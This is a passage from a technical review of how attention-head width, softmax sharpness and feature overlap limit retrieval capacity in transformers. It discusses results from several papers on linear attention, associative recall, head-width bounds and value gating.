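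When the right token scores highest, sharpening the softmax can turn even a tiny lead into a large one. A lead of 0.1 becomes a margin of 9.1 at a sharpness of 91. But sharpening multiplies the noise by the same factor, so when a wrong token scores highest, sharpening increases that token's weight instead. With five features on each side at width 128, the highest-scoring wrong token typically leads the right one by 0.43. At a sharpness of 5 it gets about nine times the right token's weight, and at 20 about 5,400 times. If any wrong token scores higher than the right one, the right token gets less than half the total weight at every sharpness.

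Competition of this kind also occurs in real language models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, used questions that depend on one supporting fact and surrounded that fact with up to 4,000 tokens of background text. As the background grew, the fact's tokens moved down the attention ranking and received less attention in total. This happened because there were more background tokens, even though each one became less likely to outrank the fact's tokens.

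Their model of the effect is short. If $K$ of $L$ tokens are useful, and each of the others has probability $p_L$ of outscoring the weakest useful one, a reader who goes down the ranking has to take

$$K + (L-K)\,p_L$$

tokens on average to collect all the useful ones. Suppose there are five useful tokens and $p_L$ halves from 2 to 1 percent while the context grows from 1,000 tokens to 4,000. The reader then has to take 45 tokens instead of 25.

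Mudarisov and colleagues also tested whether this matters for the answers. They kept only the $N$ most attended tokens at every head and looked for the smallest $N$ that left the model's loss nearly unchanged. That number rose substantially with the amount of background text in several of the four models, but weakly and unevenly in Qwen. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one often reduced the rise, so some of it was not due to ranking. The experiment also doesn't show why a background token outranks the supporting fact. Overlapping features are one possible reason, but a head may also attend to that token because it is useful elsewhere in the computation.

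### Linear attention and softmax attention

Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so comparing it with softmax shows how much the exponential contributes. Linear attention weights each value by a dot product between transformed queries and keys, which lets the model add all the key-value pairs into one matrix of fixed size instead of keeping every key. In the simplest form, this matrix is $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ from the previous section, where the noise grows with the load.

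Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, analyze both in the same setting. A query matches one of $T$ keys exactly and overlaps with each of the others by the minimum that the Welch bound allows, about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The values point in independent random directions, and retrieval counts as successful if the right value contributes more power (squared length) than all the wrong ones together. For linear attention, the ratio of the two is

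$$\frac{d}{T-d},$$

which exceeds one only while $T < 2d$. A head of width 128 can therefore hold fewer than 256 pairs, and capacity is proportional to width. For softmax the condition is

$$T - 1 < e^{2\beta(1-1/\sqrt d)},$$

approximately, so capacity grows exponentially with sharpness. At width 128 and a sharpness of 10, the limit is about 83 million tokens.

The figure of 83 million tokens depends heavily on the lenient definition of success. With that many tokens at this sharpness, the right token receives about 0.01 percent of the attention. Its value still stands out because the millions of wrong values point in random directions and mostly cancel. If the head has to put 90 percent of its attention on the right token, the same width and sharpness suffice for only about 1,000 tokens. The lenient definition is reasonable if the values are independent, but values that share a component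 don't cancel.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, get a similar contrast from random keys with Gaussian entries. For linear attention, the noise power relative to the signal is about $N/d_k$ for $N$ stored pairs, so the width has to grow in proportion to $N$. With softmax, a width of order $(\log N)^2$ is enough. The keys in this model have a typical length of $\sqrt{d_k}$. After the standard scaling, a matched key scores about $\sqrt{d_k}$ while the wrong scores have a spread of 1, so wider heads are automatically sharper. In a typical context, the two criteria give these limits for softmax:

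| Width $d_k$ | Matched score | Tokens at 90% attention | Tokens at equal signal and noise power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.0 | about 200 | about 1.2 million |
| 128 | 11.3 | about 5,500 | about 900 million |

Neither analysis gives softmax unlimited capacity at a fixed sharpness. Ghriss and Chakraborty show that, for a fixed lead, sharpness must grow with the logarithm of the context length, as in the margin calculation above.

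Softmax can need to be much sharper when the best key's lead over the others shrinks as the context grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a query with no exact match among $n$ keys scattered evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. As $n$ grows, the closest key and the next-closest keys end up at almost the same distance from the query, so the sharpness needed to select a single key grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 keys multiplies the required sharpness by 100 in three dimensions, 3.7 in eight and only 1.16 in 64.

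Ghriss and Chakraborty tested small models on multi-query associative recall, where a model sees a list of key-value pairs and must then give the values for several keys. They trained the models on at most 64 pairs and tested them on up to 1,024. Softmax attention with heads of width 64 answered everything correctly. On the longest test, Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design that can erase old entries, got 17 percent right with heads of the same width and 42 percent with heads of width 256.

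Linear attention improves if it expands the keys before storing them. An expansion that squares the overlaps reduces an overlap of 0.09 to 0.008 and raises the theoretical capacity from order $d$ to order $d^2$. One design based on this idea scored 98.5 percent on the longest test, with a fixed-size memory about a quarter the size of the softmax model's store of keys and values. The capacity of linear attention therefore depends on the size of the expanded memory as well as the width of the original keys.

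The softmax result depended on leaving out position. When Ghriss and Chakraborty added a standard rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text, accuracy on the longest test fell from 100 to 1 percent. But position helped in a second task, where each key appeared twice with different values and the model had to return the newer one. Without position information, the two identical keys got the same score, and the softmax model was right about half the time. The rotary encoding raised this to 99.8 percent for 64 keys, although accuracy fell to 16 percent for 384. Sharpening the softmax cannot separate identical keys, so the head needs a second feature to tell them apart, and that feature can disturb matching by the first.

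### Perfect retrieval with very narrow heads

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit from head width comes from Maselko (2026), in *Separate and Amplify*. The paper adapts associative recall into a task called Tuple-Structured Associative Recall, which separates matching by content from matching by position. Transformers trained on it reached perfect accuracy with single-digit head widths, and they continued to work on sequences longer than those in training. Maselko also constructs heads whose capacity approaches the number of distinct vectors that the inputs can represent. With $b$ bits per coordinate, this is about

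$$N \approx 2^{b d_k}.$$

At eight bits per coordinate, two dimensions would be enough for about 65,000 keys. With unlimited precision, there is no upper limit on the number of keys at any width of two or more.

Maselko describes three steps in the trained models: they separate the embeddings into a spherical code, project that code into the head, and amplify it until softmax selects one key. A spherical code is a set of directions with a guaranteed minimum angle between them. That angle can be very small because amplification turns even a slight difference in scores into a large one.

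A head with fewer dimensions can compensate with a sharper softmax, but the sharpness it needs rises steeply. Suppose 1,000 keys are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, so that neighbours are 0.36 degrees apart. A query pointing at one key scores 1 on that key and $\cos(0.36°)$, or about 0.99998, on its two neighbours. Putting 90 percent of the attention on the right key takes a sharpness of about 146,000. For 1,000 random keys in 128 dimensions, a sharpness of about 9.5 is enough.

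At this sharpness the scores also need high precision. The right score and the closest wrong ones are all near 146,000, and the right one differs from the others by about 3. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adjacent values in this range are 1,024 apart, so the format can't represent the difference, though a 32-bit format can.

Interference is a bigger problem for this code than rounding. If an unrelated feature adds a sideways component of 1 percent of the key's length, it turns the key by 0.57 degrees, which is more than the angle to the next key. The query then lies closer to that next key, and at a sharpness of 146,000, almost all the attention goes to the wrong token. The same disturbance would hardly matter among random keys in 128 dimensions.

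The narrow-head result is compatible with the noise formula because the two apply to different inputs. The formula assumes that queries and keys each contain several overlapping features, which the head can't fully separate. The narrow heads receive a clean code in which each key carries one feature, or one fixed combination that acts as a single identity, and numerical precision is high enough to preserve small gaps between scores. Here $s_q = s_k = 1$, training can choose the direction of every key, and no leftover features add noise. The result refutes the claim that a head of width $d$ can distinguish only about $d$ keys, but it doesn't show that a narrow head can pick out a feature from a crowded residual stream.

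Other theory shows that width matters when the model can't choose the code. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna proved in 2025 that the query-key width can greatly affect what attention can represent, even with very many heads. Their task is based on nearest-neighbour search, and a single head as wide as its input can perform it at any sequence length. Narrower heads have difficulty because two points that are far apart in the full space can be close together after projection. Adler studies a separate requirement, the width that heads need to store many relations between tokens in their weights.

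### Do similar keys make attention collapse?

Zahn and colleagues make a much more pessimistic claim, which they call the Orthogonality Constraint. They argue that reliable memory needs perpendicular keys, but training gives related facts similar embeddings because this helps a model generalize. On this view, interference between related facts is unavoidable, even with more capacity or training data.

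The first experiment stored facts about entities' attributes in a linear memory, with 384-dimensional sentence embeddings as keys. The average similarity between keys was about 0.70. Accuracy was 100 percent with one stored fact, 40 percent with five, 5 percent with 20, and 1.3 percent with 75, which is the same as guessing.

These percentages amount to one or two correct answers at every size from five facts upwards. A memory that returns nearly the same vector for every query would produce this pattern. The previous section's formula predicts such a vector when keys are similar, and a fixed offset could cancel it. The memory in this experiment had no such correction, so the result shows that a plain linear memory fails, but not how much of the failure is unavoidable.

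A later experiment in the same paper is closer to a transformer, because it used a softmax memory known as a modern Hopfield network. The facts came from Wikipedia and were much less alike, with an average similarity of 0.10. For comparison, Zahn and colleagues also searched the embeddings directly for the one most similar to the query:

| Stored facts | Direct search | Softmax memory, sharpness 8 |
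|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 97% |
| 500 | 90.5% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 0% |

Zahn and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns sharing the same continuous parameters. But a softmax memory of this kind keeps each pattern separate, as attention does. Softmax also preserves the ranking by similarity, so at a high enough sharpness it would select the same fact as the direct search. The highest sharpness they tried was 8, which the margin calculation shows is too low. Even if the right fact had similarity 1 and all the others had 0.10, the margin would be 7.2, and the right fact would get 57 percent of the attention among 1,000 facts and 21 percent among 5,000. Much of the collapse therefore seems to be due to insufficient sharpness.

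The direct search's errors are a better measure of the damage from overlap. At 1,000 facts, 12 percent of its answers were wrong, and sharpening can't fix those because a wrong fact ranked first. The share grew to 54 percent at 16,309 facts. Near-duplicates produced more errors. On laboratory measurements of wines, where sentences about the same property had an average similarity of 0.96, direct search's accuracy fell from 100 percent at ten facts to 57.5 percent at 1,000 and 28 percent at 10,000. Similar keys therefore cause retrieval errors, at least when one fixed embedding represents a whole sentence.

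Two of the same researchers, Zahn and Chana (2026), later tested whether full attention in a large language model has this problem. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, they put invented pharmacology facts into the prompt and asked for exact numerical values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 99 to 100 percent accuracy from ten facts to 7,000, which filled 97.5 percent of its context window, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the number of facts grew. It also scored 100 percent on 1,000 facts that differed only in details such as the name of a mutation, with similarities above 0.95 within each gene family. Each run had only 30 questions at each of the larger sizes, but four of five runs had no errors at any size that fit in the window.

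GPT-4o did far worse, scoring 93 percent in one run with 1,000 facts and zero in the other four. With 3,000 facts it scored zero in all five. Zahn and Chana suspect a hard context limit or systematic refusals. Interference would more plausibly cause a gradual decline, with the model returning values from similar facts, so this failure provides little evidence about overlap.

The success of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicts the broad form of the Orthogonality Constraint. Zahn and Chana accept that full attention didn't show the predicted collapse within the context window, and restrict the constraint to systems that compress their context into a fixed-size state. They offer several explanations, including the regular format of the facts, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. One likely reason is that sentences with similar embeddings can still have different keys inside a head. Two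 sentences about different mutations share almost all their words, but a head can discard what they share and match on the name of the mutation. A large model also has many heads and layers that can do this.

Exact lookup is an easy case, though. Zahn and Chana also gave the model a list of 500 facts in its prompt and asked 19 questions that required combining two of them. It answered only 31.6 percent correctly. The model may have failed to retrieve the facts or to work out which ones it needed.

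They now locate the main problem in compaction, where a system summarizes old context to make room for new text. After a summary shortened 2,000 facts by a factor of 37, the model could answer 40 percent of the questions. They interpret the loss as a return of interference. But for the other 60 percent, the model responded that it didn't have the information and never gave a wrong value, which looks more like the summary omitted facts than like the model confused them.

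Both papers promote the same alternative, an external database of "Knowledge Objects" that finds each fact by an exact key computed from its subject and relation. Their comparisons favour this design, since exact keys can't overlap. But the system must still work out the right key from a question, and in the later paper it did so only 80 percent of the time when the wording was unusual.

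## How wide must a head be for a given number of relations?

The narrow heads in Maselko's experiments had to learn only one rule, to find the key that matches the query. Other heads may have to look up arbitrary associations, such as "salt" attending to "pepper" and "king" to "queen". No general rule produces these pairs, so the head has to store each of them in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Adler calculates that, to fit them, the total key dimension of a layer must grow roughly with the number of relations divided by the width of the residual stream.

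### Recovering partners in any context

Adler's task has $m$ items, which stand for the vocabulary, and a fixed list of $m'$ directed relations of the form "item $i$ attends to item $j$". The layer receives any selection of the items as its context. For each item in the context, the layer must find all its partners that are also present.

A pair counts as related if its query-key score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is the same for all pairs. With several heads, the layer uses the highest score from any head. Adding the scores instead would make $h$ heads of width $d_k$ equivalent to one head of width $h d_k$, so for a fixed total width the number of heads would make no difference. This first version of the model leaves out softmax.

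The layer is right in every context if all related pairs in the vocabulary score above $\tau$ and all unrelated pairs score below it, because a context only removes candidates.

Adler concentrates on lists in which every item $i$ has exactly one partner, $\pi(i)$, and no two items share a partner, so $m' = m$. Any advantage of using several heads here can't come from attending to several places at once.

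### Random codes for perpendicular items

Suppose first that the stream is wide enough to give each item its own perpendicular direction. The head can then assign any key and any query to any item. Adler gives each item $j$ a random code $c_j$, a list of $d_k$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The key of item $j$ is its own code, and the query of item $i$ is its partner's code:

$$k_j = c_j, \qquad q_i = c_{\pi(i)}.$$

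The right pair scores exactly $d_k$. A wrong pair scores the sum of $d_k$ random signs, which is typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$. With the threshold at $d_k/2$, the earlier width formula for one active feature applies, with about $m^2$ wrong pairs as candidates. The expected number of errors therefore falls below one when $d_k > 8 \ln m^2 = 16 \ln m$. One head is enough, and for 50,000 items it needs about 173 dimensions. Squaring the number of items only doubles the required width.

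### Leakage from compressed embeddings

Real streams have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Adler models this with random unit-length embeddings $x_i$ in $d_{model}$ dimensions, where $d_{model}$ is much smaller than $m$. The head must now identify each item before it can assign a code.

It does this by comparing the embedding with those of all the items it serves. The overlap is 1 for the right item and about $1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$ for each of the others. If the head serves $B$ items, the query becomes

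$$q_i = \sum_{s} (x_s \cdot x_i)\, c_{\pi(s)} = c_{\pi(i)} + \text{leakage},$$

where the leakage is a weighted sum of the codes that belong to the other $B-1$ items. The keys pick up leakage in the same way. Its effect on the score follows in four steps:

1. Each coordinate of the leakage adds up about $B$ terms of size $1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$ with random signs, so its typical size is $\sqrt{B/d_{model}}$.
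2. The score multiplies the query's leakage by the key's leakage in each coordinate, which gives products of size $B/d_{model}$.
3. Summing $d_k$ such products with random signs gives about $(B/d_{model})\sqrt{d_k}$.
4. The threshold must hold for all of the roughly $m^2$ pairs, and the largest of that many random values is bigger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$.

The resulting noise is

$$\text{leakage} \approx \frac{B}{d_{model}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}.$$

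The right pair still scores about $d_k$. Keeping the noise below a fixed fraction of this signal requires

$$d_k \gtrsim \left(\frac{B}{d_{model}}\right)^2 \log m.$$

Other noise terms, where leakage meets an intended code or two intended codes meet, are smaller when $B$ exceeds $d_{model}$.

A single head has to serve all the items, so $B = m$ and the total key dimension is about $(m/d_{model})^2 \log m$. Adler's alternative is to divide the items among $m/d_{model}$ heads, each of which serves $d_{model}$ of them. Each head then needs a width of only about $\log m$, and the total is

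$$D_K \approx \frac{m}{d_{model}} \log m.$$

Reducing the number of codes that leak into each score saves a factor of $m/d_{model}$. Dividing the items further saves nothing more, because random codes produce noise of size $\sqrt{d_k \log m}$ even without leakage.

The same method works for lists in which items have several partners. Adler splits such a list into groups of at most $d_{model}$ relations, so that no item appears twice as a source or twice as a target within a group, and gives each group its own head. This takes about $m'/d_{model} + \Delta$ heads, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of relations that start or end at any one item. The number of heads therefore depends mainly on the number of relations, although one item with very many partners can raise it.

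The exact growth rate depends on the embeddings. For random embeddings with only a few nonzero entries, Adler's guarantee requires smaller groups and adds another factor of $\log m$ to the growth rate.

### The extra logarithm under softmax

In a second version of the model, each head applies softmax. The layer adds the attention weights from all heads and marks a relation wherever the sum exceeds one half. Adler's construction then needs heads of width about $(\log m)^2$ instead of $\log m$.

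The extra factor comes from the standard scaling. The construction guarantees a score of at least $\tfrac{3}{4}d_k$ for the right pair and at most $\tfrac{1}{4}d_k$ for wrong ones. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves a margin of at least $\sqrt{d_k}/2$. By the margin formula in the previous section, 90 percent attention requires a width of about 330 among 1,000 tokens and about 750 among 100,000.

A head could also get the margin from larger weights, but this causes errors when several heads contribute. For any given item, only one head has stored the partner. The others have random scores and spread their attention fairly evenly. Larger weights would make these heads concentrate on random tokens, adding their errors to the sum. Adler leaves open whether the extra logarithm is necessary.

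With $h$ heads and $\ell$ tokens, the uninvolved heads, which spread their attention evenly, together give each token a weight of about $h/\ell$. Adler's guarantee under softmax therefore applies only when the context has several times as many tokens as there are heads.

For 50,000 items in a stream of width 4,096, the formulas give these total key dimensions when all unknown constants are set to one:

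| | One head | About 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score across heads | 1,600 | 130 |
| Softmax | 1,600 | 1,400 |

Constants such as the 16 in $16 \ln m$ affect the absolute numbers, so the ratios are more informative. Under softmax, the advantage of using several heads is $m/(d_{model}\log m)$, which is only about 1.1 here. It becomes large only when the ratio of items to stream dimensions is much greater than $\log m$.

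### Does a single head really need so much more?

Adler shows the single-head penalty only for this construction and says that it is not a lower bound for every head. A better single-head design seems to exist. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix of rank $r$ in $d$ dimensions can store about $r d$ associations between random vectors, up to logarithmic factors. A head's query-key matrix has rank $d_k$, so this suggests that one head of width about $m/d_{model}$, times logarithmic factors, could store all $m$ relations. Adler's construction needs the same total width across all its heads.

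The improvement comes from identifying the item on only one side. In Adler's construction the query and the key both contain leakage, and the score multiplies the two. Translated to a head, the design of Nichani and colleagues uses a plain random projection for the query, $q_i = R x_i$, and puts all the stored relations into the keys:

$$k_j = \sum_s (x_{\pi(s)} \cdot x_j)\, R x_s.$$

The leakage in the key has length about $\sqrt{m/d_{model}}$. Its dot product with a query of length one is about $\sqrt{m/(d_{model}\, d_k)}$, while the correct pair scores about 1. The noise is therefore small once $d_k$ exceeds $m/d_{model}$ by a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes separate random vectors for the query and key sides, so it doesn't cover attention heads, which compute queries and keys from the same embeddings. The noise estimate should still carry over. Adler also trained heads instead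 of constructing them, and single heads performed worse than several narrow ones, but training may fail to find a good solution even when one exists.

A single head has a firm limit, because its query-key matrix has only $d_{model}^2$ entries however wide the head is. The August 2026 version of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves that no $d \times d$ matrix can rank the right partner first for all $n$ pairs of a large random memory if $d^2$ is below $2n\ln n$, which an earlier version had conjectured. For $d_{model} = 4{,}096$, the limit is about 630,000 pairs, or about 860,000 with a conjectured correction for finite size.

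Adler's construction meets a similar limit. Part of the leakage grows in proportion to $d_k$, just as the signal does, so widening the head doesn't reduce it relative to the signal. For a single head, this part overwhelms the signal when $m \log m$ is well above $d_{model}^2$. Several heads can exceed this limit because the maximum or the softmax keeps their matrices from merging into one. This advantage doesn't depend on the details of Adler's codes.

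The limit also assumes that the right partner must outrank the whole vocabulary. If it only has to beat the average of the strongest 1 percent of its competitors, the formula in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* allows about 2.1 million pairs at width 4,096, with a vanishing share of failures. In a context of 16 randomly chosen items, the right partner would then come first at least 86 percent of the time ($0.99^{15}$). If a head's contexts are usually short and some errors are acceptable, it may therefore store several times as many relations as a head that must never fail.

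### A lower bound from counting

Constructions show what width is enough. To show what is necessary, Adler counts. Each unit of key dimension adds one row to $W_Q$ and one to $W_K$, or $2d_{model}$ weights. If each weight holds $b$ useful bits, the layer has about $2^{2b\,d_{model} D_K}$ possible settings. It needs at least one setting for every possible list of $m'$ relations among the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, which requires

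$$D_K \gtrsim \frac{m'}{d_{model}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

Specifying a list of 50,000 relations among 50,000 items takes about 850,000 bits. In a stream of width 4,096, each key dimension has 8,192 weights, so the layer needs at least 104 key dimensions if each weight stores one bit, or 26 if each stores four. This bound holds for both of Adler's versions and for any number of heads. For sparse lists without extremely well-connected items, the construction without softmax comes within a constant factor of it.

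A weight with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information, as in Maselko's extremely narrow heads. Adler therefore also proves a version for real-valued weights. This version assumes that the scores of related and unrelated pairs differ by a fixed margin and that weights and embeddings have bounded size. These conditions exclude solutions that separate the right key from the wrong ones by a tiny gap.

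The layer must also be able to learn *any* list of the given size, though some lists need much less width. If every item attends to copies of itself, the head can use the same random projection for queries and keys, and a width of order $\log m$ is enough for any number of items $m$. The rule of an induction head is close to this case. The bound is therefore informative for arbitrary associations but much less informative for relations that follow a simple pattern.

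Finally, the bound holds only if the embeddings don't already contain the relations. Adler says that it still applies to learned embeddings, but the proof counts only settings of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the embeddings have to be the same whichever list the layer learns. If each embedding instead contains the item's own code in one half and its partner's code in the other, a single head can read the second half as its query and the first half as its key, with a width of order $\log m$. The embeddings then store the relations, and the head only compares codes. Earlier layers of a trained transformer could prepare the residual stream in a similar way, so the bound for one layer doesn't limit the whole model.

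### Tasks that need wide heads

According to Adler, narrow heads work if there are enough of them, but other results describe functions for which the width of each head matters.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2020) proves that a head can produce any table of attention weights for a sequence of $n$ tokens if its width is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent. Below that width, some tables are impossible. The paper's counterexample has two tokens, represented by the numbers 1 and 0, and a head of width one. The second token's query is always zero, so its scores are all equal and it has to divide its attention evenly.

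"Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models" concludes that head width should match the length of the sequence. Its experiments used BERT-large, a 2018 language model with a stream of width 1,024. Replacing 8 heads of width 128 with 32 heads of width 32, while keeping the number of parameters constant, slightly lowered the score on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, from 90.9 to 90.5. A model with a stream of width 512 and 32 heads of width 128 scored 90.95 with slightly fewer parameters than BERT-large. That model also had four times BERT-large's total key dimension, so its score is also consistent with Adler's theory.

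The theorem is about reproducing *every* table of weights exactly, which is far more than retrieval requires. Adler cites a proof by Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller that a width of order $\log n$ is enough to approximate attention patterns in which each token attends to only a few others. Retrieving one token needs only a pattern of this kind, so a head of width 128 can retrieve from contexts much longer than 128 tokens, even though it can't produce every distribution of attention over them.

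The nearest-neighbour task from the previous section sets a stronger limit, because adding heads doesn't easily overcome it. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, 2024, later published as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*) use random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the layer must return the one nearest to a query point. A head of width $d$ can do this with a query-key matrix that is a large multiple of the identity. Each score is then proportional to the dot product of a point and the query, and the large multiple makes the softmax sharp enough to select the highest score.

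A head of width $r < d$ reads only part of each point. Of two candidates $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first is nearer to the query $y$ if $(x_1 - x_2)\cdot y$ is positive, and all $d$ dimensions contribute to this dot product. In 64 dimensions, a head that reads 16 of them selects the nearer point about two times in three, and a head that reads 32 selects it about three times in four. Adding the outputs of many such heads returns a mixture of the two points rather than one of them.

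Amsel and colleagues prove that, with two candidates, the number of heads needed for a given accuracy grows as a power of $d/r$, and the exponent rises as the permitted error falls. For heads of width one and a relative squared error of 5 percent, at least on the order of $d^5$ heads are needed. The proof lets each head set its attention weights by any function of the projected points, so neither higher precision nor a sharper softmax would help. For a variant in which each candidate has a fixed bonus or penalty, even heads whose width is 99 percent of $d$ are not enough when $d$ is large, unless their number or their output weights grow exponentially.

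A second layer can help by taking a majority vote. For two candidates, about $d^3$ heads of width one are then enough at a fixed error. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than $d$ can work for every number of candidates. In their experiments with 16 points in 64 dimensions, a one-layer transformer needed heads of width 64, and 128 heads of width 32 failed. Adding layers reduced the gap between narrow and full-width heads but did not close it.

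*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) finds a similar limit for in-context regression, in which a model must predict the output for a new input from example input-output pairs. Transformers of every size tested failed unless their heads were nearly as wide as the inputs.

### Why both results can be true

The two theories assume different score margins. In Adler's task, the right partner leads by a fixed fraction of the maximum score, so a narrow head can add considerable noise without changing the answer. In the nearest-neighbour task, all the candidates are random, and the best one may lead only slightly. For two candidates in 4,096 dimensions, the difference between their overlaps with the query is typically about 0.02. A random projection to 128 dimensions adds an error of about 0.12, which is usually enough to hide that difference. If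 the query were a slightly corrupted copy of one candidate, with an overlap of 0.9, the same head would almost always choose correctly.

The tasks also differ in whether heads can divide the work. Each head can handle its own part of a list of relations, but nearest-neighbour search cannot be split this way because one simple rule applies to all points and every comparison uses all the dimensions. Adler's bound is therefore on the total key dimension of a layer, while the bound of Amsel and colleagues is on the width of each head.

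Amsel and colleagues report that nearly every transformer sets the number of heads to $d_{model}/d_k$, so the total key dimension equals the width of the residual stream and adding heads makes each one narrower. Narrow heads should be enough for matching a name or a stored association, but not for fine comparisons between similar vectors. Tokui and colleagues found that their models with the widest heads did best at long-context retrieval, so the usual choice isn't always the best one. Their result is consistent with both the softmax requirement and the low-rank limit, so it doesn't establish which was responsible.

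### Can the head use all the pairs it stores?

With constants set to one, a head of width 128 in a residual stream of width 4,096 could store about 48,000 pairs in its query-key weights. Another proposal is that the value-output weights may limit the number of useful pairs more tightly than interference does, because what a head copies depends only on the token it attends to.

Suppose token A appears early in a text, and the model should predict D if the current token is B, and E if it is C. The head can store both pairs, B with A and C with A. But when it gives all its attention to A, it writes the same vector, $W_O W_V x_A$, in both cases, so it can't produce D for one and E for the other. If 48,000 pairs share 1,000 keys, the head has at most 1,000 different outputs at full attention, or one for every 48 pairs.

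Two heads can solve small versions of this problem together. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a solution in which one head makes the prediction that fits the current token, and the other cancels that prediction if the required earlier token is missing.

This limit doesn't affect Adler's one-partner lists, where each key belongs to a single query. It also doesn't matter when many queries need the same content, such as when several verbs look up the same subject. After the head has copied A, the residual stream at the current position still contains B or C, so a later layer can combine it with A to predict D or E. The proposed limit therefore applies only to what one head can output by itself, and the evidence for it so far comes from toy models.

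## What happens to interference in the content a head copies?

A head that gives all its attention to the right token $j^*$ can still return corrupted content. Its output is $W_O v_{j^*}$, and $v_{j^*}$ contains every feature of that token that survives $W_V$, wanted or not. If four unwanted features at strength 1 survive in random directions along with the wanted one, they shift the reading of the wanted feature by about $\sqrt{4/128} \approx 0.18$ in a head of width 128. A sharper softmax doesn't reduce this error, because it changes only the weights of the values. $W_O$ can discard whole directions, but because it is linear, it can't remove a small error from a direction it keeps.

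Averaging over several tokens sometimes reduces interference. If the head divides its attention evenly among nine tokens that all carry the wanted feature, and their other features are unrelated, the signal stays the same and the noise falls to a third. Averaging also reduces the error from slightly misdirected attention. When 10 percent of the weight is spread evenly over 100 wrong tokens with unrelated values, it adds a vector only about 1 percent as long as a typical value. If the same 10 percent falls on a single wrong token, the error is ten times as large.

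Softmax weights also sum to one even when no token in the context is relevant, so a head always outputs an average of some values. Trained models often reduce this effect with an attention sink, a fixed position, usually the first token, that collects the unwanted weight and has a short value vector. In a 350-million-parameter model that Wang trained, the first token received 11 percent of the attention on average, and its value vectors were about a third as long as those of later tokens.

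### Filtering values in a single head

Wang isolated the problem in a task for one head with 64 dimensions. The task uses 64, 128, 256 or 512 features, which gives loads of 1, 2, 4 and 8 features per dimension. The feature directions are perpendicular at a load of 1 and random at higher loads. Each sequence has 64 items, and each item carries exactly one feature. Sixteen of the features are relevant, and an item carries one of these with probability 0.15, so a typical sequence has about ten relevant items. A linear readout of the head's output must detect which relevant features are present. The keys are random tags unrelated to the items' features, so the head can't use attention to avoid the irrelevant items.

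The error of an ordinary head grew rapidly with load, and a rough estimate from the Welch bound shows why. Assuming all features are about equally common, the other 63 items add no noise to the reading of a feature at a load of 1. Even with the best linear readout, they add noise of about 0.70 times the signal at a load of 2 and 0.93 times at a load of 8.

Wang then added a gate, which multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the value's length:

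$$g_j = \sigma\!\left(8\left(\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sqrt d} - \tau\right)\right), \qquad v_j \leftarrow g_j v_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a learned threshold. With this gate, the error was close to that of an informed oracle, a head trained and tested with every irrelevant value set to zero. Without a gate, letting the head put some of its attention on nothing didn't help.

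Length can distinguish relevant items from irrelevant ones because $W_V$ can project every item onto the 16 dimensions that the relevant features span. Relevant items then keep a length of 1, while irrelevant ones shrink to about $\sqrt{16/64} = 0.5$. A threshold between the two lengths separates them. Wang doesn't report whether the trained head works this way.

The gate's advantage vanished when the keys revealed the items' features. The head then put almost all its attention on relevant items, and the ordinary head did as well as the oracle.

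This task is easier than the problem at the start of the section, because the unwanted features are in separate items. A gate of this kind multiplies a whole value by one number, so it can't change the ratio of wanted to unwanted features within the same value. Wang's decomposition shows this limitation. The gated output is $Z_i$ times an ordinary weighted average of the values, where $Z_i = \sum_m a_{im} g_m$ is the share of the attention that the gates let through and token $j$ has the weight $a_{ij} g_j / Z_i$.

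Gating is therefore equivalent to redistributing the head's attention and then multiplying its output by $Z_i$. For example, if two tokens have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective weights become 0.93 and 0.07, and the output is multiplied by 0.58. The gate can suppress an unwanted token, but it can't remove interference from the content of a token the head keeps.

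### Learned sinks and value gates in language models

Wang also trained language models with about 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters on web text, using three random seeds for each design. One design adds a learned sink, a number $b$ for each head in the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

A learned sink works like an extra position with a value of zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b uses one. Other designs add a gate to the learned sink, either the length gate described above or a projection gate, $g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j + c)$, which depends on the value's direction as well as its length.

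The table shows how much each addition reduces the loss, in nats. A reduction of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1 percent more probability on average.

| Parameters | Learned sink | Length gate added to sink | Projection gate added to sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 | −0.0008 | 0.0036 |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0065 |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
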